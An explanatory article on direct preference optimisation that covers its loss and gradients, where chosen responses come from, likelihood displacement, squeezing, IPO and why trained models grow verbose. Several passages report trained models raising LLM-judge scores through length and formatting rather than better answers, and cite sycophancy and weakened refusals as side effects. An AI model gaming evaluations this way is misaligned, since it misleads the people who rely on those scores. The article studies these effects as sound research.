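# Where preferred responses come from in direct preference optimisation

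## How direct preference optimisation learns from pairs of responses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example has a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one, and training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a reward model, a separate model that scores responses. The language model then writes responses, and developers adjust it to favour those that score well. DPO needs no reward model, and the language model does not have to write new responses during training. Developers can collect the pairs once and train on them as on any other labelled dataset.

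The preferred response in each pair can come from a person, a stronger model or the model being trained. The choice of source affects what the model learns, sometimes in ways its developers did not intend.

DPO is still in use. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert names Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3 among the 2025 models trained with DPO or a variant of it. He says that DPO can produce a good model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineering resources to get higher peak performance by other means.

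### The loss and its gradient

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. It writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines the probability of a response as the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. These products are very small, so the formulas use logarithms. DPO also needs a reference model, which is a frozen model, usually a copy of the policy from before DPO began.

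Write x for the prompt, y_w for the chosen (winning) response and y_l for the rejected (losing) one. Every response then has an implicit reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here π_θ is the policy and π_ref the reference model. The constant β, which the developer sets, controls how firmly training holds the policy to the reference model; 0.1 is a common value, and larger values hold it closer. The implicit reward is positive if the policy is now more likely to write the response than the reference model is, and negative if it is less likely. Subtracting the rejected response's implicit reward from the chosen one's gives the reward margin m, and the loss for the pair depends on m alone:

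$$m = \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The formula follows from the objective of RLHF itself, which is to maximise expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. For any reward function r, the policy that does this best has a known form:

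$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z(x) is a normalising constant, a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute. Solving for the reward gives β log(π*/π_ref) plus β log Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues substitute this reward into the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, under which a judge prefers one response to another with probability σ(difference in reward). Both responses answer the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel, leaving σ(m) as the predicted probability that the judge prefers the chosen response. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

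How hard a pair pulls on the policy depends on the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

A training step moves against the gradient, so the bracketed term raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The pair's weight is σ(−m). Suppose β is 0.1 and, partway through training, the policy makes the chosen response about 20 times as likely as the reference model does, and the rejected response about 1/1,100 as likely. The log-ratios are then +3 and −7, the implicit rewards are 0.3 and −0.7, and the margin is 1.0. The loss is about 0.31 and the weight about 0.27. The table compares this pair with three other cases.

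| State of the pair (β = 0.1) | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| The worked pair | +3 | −7 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Both responses less probable | −2 | −12 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Wrong order | −7 | +3 | −1.0 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

A pair that the policy ranks wrongly gets nearly three times the weight of one that it ranks correctly by the same margin. In the third row, the chosen response has become about seven times less probable than it was, yet the loss is the same as for the worked pair because the probability of the rejected response has fallen further. Lambert points to a training run on a small Olmo model in which this can happen, with the margin widening while the log-probability of the chosen response gradually falls. The loss doesn't reach zero at any value of m, so the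 margin has no upper limit.

One piece of theory shows why the writers matter. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, asked which policy minimises the loss if the chosen responses come from one distribution, π_w, and the rejected ones come independently from another, π_l. Their answer is a policy proportional to π_ref multiplied by (π_w/π_l) to the power 1/β. Put in terms of the implicit reward, that is

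$$\hat r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

So the ideal policy favours any feature more typical of the chosen writer's responses than of the rejected writer's. That includes accuracy, if the chosen writer is more accurate, but also a habit of opening with "Certainly", if only the chosen writer has it. Real training stops well short of this optimum, and a network cannot represent every distribution, so I think the formula shows the direction in which training changes the policy, but not by how much.

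### Where the responses come from

A policy might answer the prompt "Why does bread go stale?" with "Bread goes stale because it dries out." That is half right. Bread hardens largely because its starch recrystallises after baking, so even a well-wrapped loaf goes stale. The developer can use the policy's answer as the rejected response, but needs a better one to pair with it.

A person could write the preferred response: "Mostly it's the starch setting again after baking. Don't keep the loaf in the fridge." Alternatively, a stronger model, the teacher, could write it from the prompt alone, perhaps beginning "Certainly! Bread goes stale for two main reasons:" and continuing with a numbered list with bold headings. Both responses are off-policy, meaning that the policy didn't write them. They correct the mistake, but they also differ from the rejected response in tone, length and layout, which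 are unrelated to the mistake.

A developer can also put the prompt to a pool of models and have a judge rank the answers. The standard example is the dataset that Cui, Yuan and colleagues built from 63,967 prompts in *UltraFeedback* (2023). For each prompt, they collected answers from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 then scored the four answers together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a written reason for each score. For the bread prompt, the teacher's list might get top marks and "it dries out" a low one. To reduce the risk that a writing style would come to stand for quality, Cui and colleagues included models of several sizes from the same family, so that similar prose would appear at different levels of quality. This loosens the link between style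 and score, but it doesn't correct for any preference GPT-4 itself has for a particular style.

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) turned those scores into pairs. They used the answer with the highest mean score as the chosen response and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected one. They didn't always reject the worst answer because a random pick kept the data varied and made the task harder. With β at 0.1, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, in runs that typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 processors. The trained model scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades, against 6.86 for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Newer models have long since surpassed both, but other researchers adopted the recipe, and Lambert credits Zephyr, along with Tülu 2, with starting a surge of research on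 this kind of training.

No Mistral model belonged to the UltraFeedback pool, so Zephyr learned its preferences entirely from other models' text. In the original method, the reference model writes both responses and people label them. For borrowed datasets whose source model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues advised first training the model to reproduce the chosen responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so that the reference model would start closer to the source of the data.

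Sampling from the policy follows that original procedure, usually with a reward model in place of the human labellers. The developer draws several answers to the bread prompt, one of which might read "Bread goes stale because it dries out and its starch hardens." If the reward model ranks that answer first, it becomes the chosen response, and a low-ranked sample becomes the rejected one. The two sound alike because the same model wrote both. The drawback is that if no sample mentions starch, the chosen response won't either.

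A teacher-revised response is a compromise in which another model corrects the policy's answer. In the bread example, the corrected answer is "Bread goes stale because its starch hardens after baking, even if it does not dry out." *P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes correction by people or a stronger AI as one of the two main ways of making pairs for models that take images as well as text, and Pan and colleagues cite earlier work that used a "response improver" to polish the current model's output. Both responses in the bread pair open with "Bread goes stale because", and the gradients for those shared tokens cancel exactly, so the training signal begins where the responses first differ.

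The policy can also correct its own answer if instructed to find the fault. A self-revised response might read "Bread goes stale because it dries out and its starch becomes firm", which is better but still vague about which cause matters more. Self-revision can only repair faults that the policy can detect.

### On-policy by degrees

A response is usually called on-policy if it was sampled from the policy or from the checkpoint at which its DPO training starts. A stricter definition includes only samples from the policy at the current step. The two definitions agree at the first step but not afterwards, because every update changes the policy while the stored pairs stay the same. In the worked pair, the rejected response has a log-ratio of −7, so it is about 1,100 times less probable than when the policy generated it. Further training on it corrects a mistake that the policy has almost stopped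 making. Developers can sample new pairs between rounds of training or continuously, but this takes more computing. Lambert describes the data for LFM2, a 2025 model from Liquid AI, as "semi-online", between fixed pairs and continuous sampling.

Zhang and colleagues call a response on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some small threshold probability, whoever wrote it. A sentence written by a person could therefore qualify, provided the model might well have written it too. An answer that the policy has revised itself might not qualify, because the policy writes the revision with its first draft and an instruction in context, while DPO trains on it as a reply to the question alone, to which the policy might seldom have given that answer. The pairs of Zhang and colleagues have a similar mismatch, since their model generates one chosen response from an image and an enlarged crop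 of the relevant part, but training presents only the original image.

Who wrote a response is therefore only a rough guide to its probability under the policy, and neither determines how good the response is. For example, the policy assigns high probability to "Bread goes stale because it dries out", which is a poor answer, and low probability to the words of the teacher's numbered list, which is a good one. A lightly revised response can be good while most of its words remain probable. When an experimenter replaces the policy's samples with a teacher's answers, quality usually rises and probability usually falls, so either could cause a change in the trained model.

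The probability of a chosen response matters because of how the network's output layer works. The gradient that raises a token's log-probability pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.05 for a token at 95% and 0.99 for a token at 1%. In a teacher-written response, the largest pushes therefore fall on the words that the policy was least likely to use, which may be matters of style, such as "Certainly", as easily as content, such as "starch". Zhang and colleagues give a different reason. They argue that the gradient vanishes for a chosen response that the reference model would almost never write, because the implicit reward divides by a number close to zero. But the policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so the numerator is equally small. Every log-ratio therefore starts at zero and every pair starts with weight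 0.5, however strange the text.

An experimenter can try to separate the effect of a response's writer from the effect of its quality in two ways. One is to keep the writer fixed and vary the quality, for instance by choosing the best of the policy's samples in one run and a middling one in another. The other is to vary the writer and match the responses on a reward model's score. Both designs depend on a scorer, and a scorer that gives lists higher scores will count the teacher's use of lists as quality.

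### How experimenters measure the result

The same difficulty arises after training, since most of the experiments rely on a language model to judge the results. In AlpacaEval 2, the trained model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge, giving the probability that it prefers the trained model's answer to each instruction. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. Zephyr's reported win rate of 90.6% is not comparable with later figures because it came from an earlier version of AlpacaEval with a much weaker baseline, OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

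Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily one could move the plain win rate. They took the baseline model itself and merely told it to be concise or to give as much detail as possible; its win rate went from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their remedy was a regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

$$\text{logit } P(\text{model preferred}) = \text{model} + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta\,\text{length}}{\text{s.d.}}\right) + \text{instruction}$$

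The first term represents the model's general strength, and the last represents how hard the instruction is for it relative to the baseline. The middle term divides the difference in length by its standard deviation and flattens the result so that very large differences add little. Setting the middle term to zero and averaging the predictions gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how the model would have done with answers as long as the baseline's. The range for the same model shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction only covers length, so a model can still gain from lists or a confident tone.

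Arena-Hard uses harder questions. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, filtered 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts down to 500, mostly technical ones. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 twice, with the order swapped the second time. Here too, an instruction to add detail alone raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 44.5 to 53.5. When Li and colleagues controlled for length and the density of headings, bold text and lists, the detailed version lost its advantage, scoring 39.8 against 41.7 for the plain one. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, version 2.0 has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, and uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

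Rankings on Arena-Hard agree closely with human votes across a set of well-known models, but a training trick that raises a model's score on the benchmark may not make people prefer its responses. Arena, which runs the voting site Chatbot Arena, raised a similar objection when critics cited a gain on Arena-Hard as evidence about the site. It said the benchmark is static and uses a language model as judge, with no human labels. However, length and formatting can also influence human votes. When LMSYS (2024) adjusted the Chatbot Arena ranking for length and markdown, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

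A model used as a judge may also favour models from its own family. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than human voters did, and Anthropic's lower. This bias matters a good deal for experiments that compare sources of responses. In a common setup, GPT-4 models write some of the chosen responses, score the candidates and judge the trained policy, so a policy that has adopted GPT-4's style can rank higher without answering questions any better.

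## Why the reward margin can grow without limit

When judges disagree about a pair, the DPO loss has a best margin. Suppose a fraction p of judges prefer answer A to answer B, and the dataset includes all their votes. If m is the margin of A over B, the average loss is

$$L(m) = -p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin m is σ(m) − p, so the loss is lowest at m = log(p/(1 − p)). This margin is 2.2 if 90% of judges prefer A, and 4.6 if 99% do.

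Most preference datasets label each pair only once, so p is 1 and the derivative is −σ(−m). This is negative at every margin, so no finite margin minimises the loss. A larger β doesn't help, because the loss still falls as the policy moves away from the reference model. Azar and colleagues raised this objection in 2023. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarises their argument that near-deterministic preferences lead DPO to overfit the pairs and ignore the penalty for leaving the reference model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives their explanation that DPO removes the separately trained reward model, which provides regularisation.

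The margin grows more slowly as it gets larger, because a pair's gradient weight falls from 0.007 at a margin of 5 to 0.00005 at a margin of 10. A real run therefore ends with finite margins. But common optimisers such as Adam divide each step by the recent size of the gradient, which partly offsets a decline shared by all the pairs.

### A ceiling for the chosen response, no floor for the rejected one

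A probability can't exceed 1, so its logarithm can't exceed 0. That caps the implicit reward of the chosen response:

$$\hat r(x,y_w) \le -\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$$

The rejected response has no matching limit. Its log-probability can fall towards minus infinity, and every further fall widens the margin.

The ceiling on a chosen response's reward depends on how probable the response was under the reference model. With β at 0.1, a response with a reference log-probability of −60 can gain at most 6, while one at −600 can gain 60. Length and unfamiliarity both lower a response's log-probability. In a mathematics experiment in *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024), the policy's own chosen solutions had an average log-probability of about −0.36 per token, compared with −1.43 for the solutions supplied with the dataset. For a 200-token solution, those averages give ceilings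 of about 7 and 29.

No policy gets near the ceiling, because it would have to write that one response every time. The extra room matters because small gains per token add up. If the policy makes each token of a 300-token response 19% more probable, the log-probability rises by about 51 and the implicit reward by 5.1, which is enough to bring the loss down to 0.006 with no change to the rejected response. A response that started at a log-probability of −600 can rise this much, and a general shift towards the teacher's style might produce that rise without any gain in accuracy. If the response started at −60, the policy would have to write that exact text about once in every 8,000 attempts to achieve the same rise. With familiar text, then, most of a large margin has to come from making the rejected response less probable.

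### How both probabilities can fall together

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that the loss approaches its minimum as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, whatever non-zero probability the chosen response has. To observe this, they trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs (passes through the data), whereas DPO usually makes about one. The log-probabilities of both responses fell, but the rejected response's fell faster.

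Probabilities over all possible responses sum to 1, so any probability the pair loses must go to other responses. Cho and colleagues found that the combined probability of the two responses declined, and concluded that the policy was shifting towards text outside the data. The decline is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Any particular response of a few hundred tokens has a minute probability from the start, so its decline frees almost no probability and doesn't show which responses became more likely. Their toy model gives more direct evidence, because it has only four prompts with four responses each and the probability of every response can be seen. In that model, DPO left some prompts with high probabilities on responses that appeared in no pair.

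In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called the fall in the chosen responses' log-probability "likelihood displacement" and reproduced it with a single training prompt. They first trained the model to give the preferred one-word answer to prompts asking whether it agrees with a statement, then ran DPO on one prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as "yes".

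The cause is how a network scores words. It compresses the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and multiplies this by a vector for each word in its vocabulary. Suppose the vectors have only one dimension, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of their difference, −1 − (−2) = +1. One unit of movement lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, and raises that of "Yes" by 1. The margin between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but the model also becomes more likely to answer "Yes". Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, and training changes the word vectors too, but the difference between similar responses can still point away from both.

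For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings at each position, giving H_w for the chosen response and H_l for the rejected one. They then compute a similarity score, CHES:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A high score marks a pair likely to cause displacement. In one experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests instead lowered its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the drop. On this account, two samples from one model, or a response and a lightly revised version of it, carry more risk than a pair from different writers, because they are more likely to have similar internal representations in the network.

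### The squeezing effect

Making a response less likely can also concentrate probability on whatever the policy already favoured. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this the squeezing effect and attributes it to badly applied gradient ascent, meaning steps that raise the loss on a text to lower its probability.

A four-word example reproduces this effect. When a step lowers the log-probability of a word with probability p, that word's score falls in proportion to 1 − p, and every other word's score rises in proportion to its own probability. The table shows one large step against the rarest word and one against the most common, both from the same starting distribution.

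| Word | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| C | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

In the first case, A gains 10 points. Less than one of those points can have come from D, and the rest come from B and C, which the training step did not target. In the second case, the probability spreads among the alternatives. A rejected response sampled from the policy itself contains mostly words like A, while one from a different model contains more words like D.

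DPO does not protect rare words, since an improbable rejected response starts with the same weight as a likely one. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that still have a disproportionate gradient when the loss is already small. If squeezing continues far enough, it takes probability away from every response except the one in which the policy is most confident, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026).

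Squeezing and likelihood displacement are better treated as separate effects, although *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats them as the same thing. Squeezing of this kind operates after the responses have diverged. When both responses follow the same text, as in the "No" and "Never" experiment, the chosen word's gradient cancels the changes to every other word's score, so squeezing can't explain the result.

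### Four combinations of writers

Yan and colleagues argue that DPO gradually turns into mere suppression of rejected responses. They differentiate the loss with respect to each response's probability and find

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L/\partial\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\partial\mathcal L/\partial\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)} = -\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}$$

The factor 1 − p, where p is a token's probability, explains the imbalance between chosen and rejected responses better than derivatives with respect to the responses' probabilities do. The factor shrinks as a chosen token becomes likely and approaches its maximum as a rejected token becomes rare. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the derivative for that response grows without limit while the one for the chosen response approaches zero, but this depends on measuring change in probabilities. In log-probabilities,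 the two responses have equal and opposite coefficients, and the appendix to *3D-Properties* itself finds that the gradients for individual tokens are of similar size.

In a toy network with four prompts and ten responses, the chosen responses gained probability at first, then lost it along with the rejected ones while the two responses that appeared in no pair gained. Yan and colleagues warn that the toy network exaggerates the effect because it trains on the same few items hundreds of times.

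They then trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems. For the on-policy pairs, the 33-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst after being shown the standard solution. For the off-policy pairs, the chosen responses were the dataset's own solutions, and the rejected responses came from a weaker 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-4 also graded the final test answers. The table gives the 33B model's average log-probability per token before and after training, and the share of test answers that earned full marks.

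| Chosen / rejected writer | Chosen log-prob. (33B) | Rejected log-prob. (33B) | Full marks, 33B | Full marks, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | – | 44.5% | 32.2% |
| Baichuan / Baichuan | −0.360 → −0.363 | −0.363 → −0.367 | 47.5% | 37.1% |
| Dataset / Baichuan | −1.431 → −1.273 | −0.353 → −0.425 | 44.2% | 32.9% |
| Baichuan / Qwen | −0.346 → −0.344 | −1.120 → −1.433 | 44.5% | 28.3% |
| Dataset / Qwen | −1.284 → −1.227 | −1.145 → −1.223 | 46.6% | 26.8% |

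Training on Baichuan's own pairs worked best for both models, and it changed the probability of the rejected responses least, as Yan and colleagues predicted. It was also the only combination in which the chosen responses became less probable, so a drop in their probability is a poor measure of damage by itself.

The other results are less consistent. The 33B model came within a point of its best result when trained on pairs with no Baichuan text. The 13B model did worst on such pairs, even though the probability of its rejected responses fell less than with either mixed combination. The 13B model also trained on the 33B model's solutions because it couldn't write enough good ones itself, so strictly speaking, none of its data was on-policy. Yan and colleagues justify the substitution by the two models' shared training data and similar log-probabilities. Their reasoning suggests that a text's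 familiarity to the model matters more than its source.

### Does unfamiliar text make the gradient vanish?

Every pair has a weight of 0.5 at the first training step, which contradicts the claim by Zhang and colleagues that the gradient vanishes for improbable chosen responses. The weight falls later in training, but only once the policy has learned to separate the pair, and the margin has to reach 4.6 before the weight drops to 0.01. The Baichuan figures allow a rough estimate of how soon that happens, assuming that both responses are 200 tokens long and that β is 0.1, the value in the experiment. When the chosen responses are the dataset's solutions and the rejected ones are the model's own, the chosen log-probability rises by about 32 and the rejected one falls by about 15, giving a margin of 4.6 and a weight of 0.01. When both solutions come from Baichuan, the margin is about 0.02 and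 the weight is still 0.495. These are averages, and individual pairs will vary a good deal.

So a weaker claim still holds, that off-policy pairs can lose their gradient sooner because the policy can more easily distinguish the two responses. Whether this wastes the data depends on which differences the policy used. If the dataset's terse textbook style was enough to separate the responses, little gradient remains for learning the mathematics.

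Zhang and colleagues also say that the policy can never learn a response outside the reference model's range, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence would be infinite. But standard language models assign every token a nonzero probability. A policy that always wrote a response with a reference log-probability of −600 would have a divergence of 600, which is large but finite. DPO also compares log-ratios for the two responses in each pair rather than computing this divergence.

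### Drift on the words that a pair shares

Making the two responses nearly identical doesn't remove the problem. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a model for therapy dialogues with autistic children from agreeing with a child's mistakes or following the child off the subject. They had GPT-4.1 edit the model's short replies as little as possible to turn a bad reply into a good one, or the reverse. DPO on 912 pairs of original and edited replies raised the share that GPT-4.1 judged non-sycophantic from 58% to 87% for a model built on Qwen2.5-7B.

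The replies also deteriorated. Their average length on the sycophancy test rose from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens, and the rate of repeated four-word sequences rose from 1.0% to 4.1%. When Lai and colleagues gave the model a reference reply up to its last word, it was much less likely than before to produce the token that ends a response. They also compared DPO with a variant that gives less weight to shared tokens. The two methods changed the edited words by similar amounts, but DPO changed the shared words more.

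Gradients for shared words cancel only while the text before them is identical. After the first edit, the same word appears in two different contexts, and DPO raises its probability in one and lowers it in the other. This happens to the token that ends each response in every pair. If the 1 − p factor makes the downward push stronger, the policy could become less likely to stop. Lai and colleagues show only that the changes occur together. The chosen responses in their training data were also about a quarter longer than the rejected ones, which could have encouraged longer output.

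Their variant was trained on the same pairs, however, and its replies averaged 7.8 tokens, with 0.3% repetition and 92% free of sycophancy. It doubles the weight of edited tokens in the rejected response and halves the weight of shared ones, but leaves the weights in the chosen response unchanged. Part of the benefit may come from this asymmetry, since training now pushes the probability of shared tokens up more than down.

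### Giving the margin a target

Azar and colleagues' alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the endless slope with a target. Write h for the chosen log-ratio minus the rejected one, which is the margin before multiplication by β. The loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where τ does the job of β. With τ at 0.1 the target is 5, so the policy should favour the chosen response over the rejected one about 148 times as strongly as the reference model does. Beyond that, the gradient reverses. A DPO pair with a margin of 5 and β at 0.1 has an h of 50.

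IPO's target is finite because of the function it maximises. Both methods can be derived from an objective that maximises a function of p, the probability that a judge prefers a response, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. DPO uses log(p/(1 − p)), which is infinite when p is 1, while IPO uses p itself, which can't exceed 1. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) cites a synthetic experiment by Azar and colleagues in which DPO overfitted and IPO didn't. On real mathematics problems, Yan and colleagues found almost no difference. IPO got full marks on 30.0% of their MATH test and DPO on 29.9%, and DPO did better at writing poems.

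IPO fixes only the difference between the log-ratios. Both responses can still become less probable, as *Preference as Reward* notes, and Razin and colleagues observed displacement under IPO too. Reaching the target also does not guarantee that the policy prefers the chosen response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that the ranking stays wrong if the reference model favoured the rejected response by more than the target. If the teacher's chosen response starts at a log-probability of −600 and the policy's own rejected response at −60, a target of 5 narrows the gap from 540 to 535. A large DPO margin can also leave most of such a gap in place. A later section describes a refusal run that achieved a perfect margin without changing the model's behaviour.

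A finite target also does not determine which features produce the margin. Over 300 tokens of unfamiliar text, an average gain of 0.017 per token is enough to reach a margin of 5, and a slight change of style could provide that gain.

Cho and colleagues instead limit how much the rejected response can add to the margin. Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the policy's probability for that response with a weighted average of the policy's probability (weight λ) and the reference model's (weight 1 − λ). With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the rejected response can add no more than 0.07 to the margin, however improbable it becomes, so any margin beyond that must come from the chosen response. They also prove that, for a single pair, the chosen response keeps at least half its original probability as long as the loss falls at every step.

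A more common remedy adds a likelihood term for the chosen response:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The total upward weight on the chosen response becomes βσ(−m) + α. With β at 0.1 and α at 1, both common settings, DPO contributes 0.05 at the start and the added term contributes 1. DPO's contribution then shrinks as the margin grows, while α stays fixed. In the 100-epoch Qwen run, this combination pushed the probability of the chosen responses towards 1 and took the policy far from the reference model. When Cho and colleagues mapped the loss with α at 0.1 and 0.01, it had the same defect as plain DPO.

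In ordinary training the differences were modest. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.7 with DPO, 73.5 with the added term and 74.3 with Bounded-DPO, each from a single run. Razin and colleagues found that adding the term preserved refusals less well than removing pairs with high CHES scores. The term amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, so its effect depends on where those responses come from. It mostly reinforces what the policy already does when they are the policy's own samples, but when they come from a teacher, it trains the policy to copy features such as an opening "Certainly!" or a numbered list along with the facts.

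## Length: why trained models write longer responses

Length is one of the easiest surface shortcuts to detect, because researchers only need to count tokens before and after training. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) did this in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* for Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two datasets of human preferences. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH) contain pairs of assistant replies, and TL;DR contains pairs of short summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens versus 75.7 in HH (5% longer) and 37.9 versus 35.2 in TL;DR (8% longer).

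After DPO, the model's answers to held-out prompts were about twice as long, on average, as the responses in the datasets. In one HH conversation, a user asks whether anyone can drive a U-Haul removal van. Before DPO, the model answered "No." Afterwards, it wrote a paragraph about petrol stations, buying a driver's manual on Amazon and the benefits to the environment, without answering the question. Park and colleagues chose their examples to make their own remedy look good, so this one is probably worse than average.

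With β at 0.1, the answers on HH grew to almost twice the length of the SFT model's within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. Further training increased only the length of the answers and the distance from the reference model.

### How a small gap becomes a large one

The implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

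With β at 0.1, an average gain of 0.01 per token contributes 0.4 for a 400-token response and 0.1 for a 100-token one. If both responses make this gain and the longer one is the chosen response, the margin widens by 0.3, although the policy has learned nothing about which response is better. If the longer one is the rejected response, the margin narrows by 0.3. These effects cancel in a dataset where chosen responses are longer as often as they are shorter, and by similar amounts. If chosen responses tend to be longer, the effects cancel only partly.

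DPO affects length through the token that ends a response. A 400-token response has 399 earlier points at which it could have ended. DPO raises the probability of continuing at each of those points in a chosen response and lowers it in a rejected one. Tiny changes in this probability can have a large effect on length. A policy with a 1% chance of ending at every token writes 100 tokens on average. Cutting that chance to 0.5% doubles the average but raises the log-probability of continuing by only 0.005 per token.

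Pan and colleagues' formula for the ideal policy gives an estimate of how much longer responses become. It raises the ratio between the chosen and rejected distributions to the power 1/β, which is 10 when β is 0.1. The estimate assumes that responses have a constant chance of ending at each token, which suits HH fairly well because the standard deviation of its lengths is nearly as large as the mean. Chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, so each additional token raises the ratio by 0.066%, which the tenth power increases to 0.66%. A reference model that averages 78 tokens then becomes a policy that averages about 158. With β at 0.5 the average is only 87, and at 0.05 it has no limit.

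Park and colleagues also found that smaller values of β produced longer answers. The calculation closely matches the doubling they observed, but this is partly luck, since real training stops short of the optimum and the distribution of lengths across a whole dataset differs from the distribution for any one prompt. Still, the calculation shows why a 5% length gap in the data can make answers more than 5% longer. SFT on the chosen responses would teach the model to write about 80 tokens, whereas DPO exaggerates the difference between the chosen and rejected responses.

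### Length in the implicit reward

Park and colleagues then examined how well length predicted the implicit reward. Length explained 30–46% of the variance in reward for answers that the trained policies wrote themselves, but little or none of it for the responses in the dataset.

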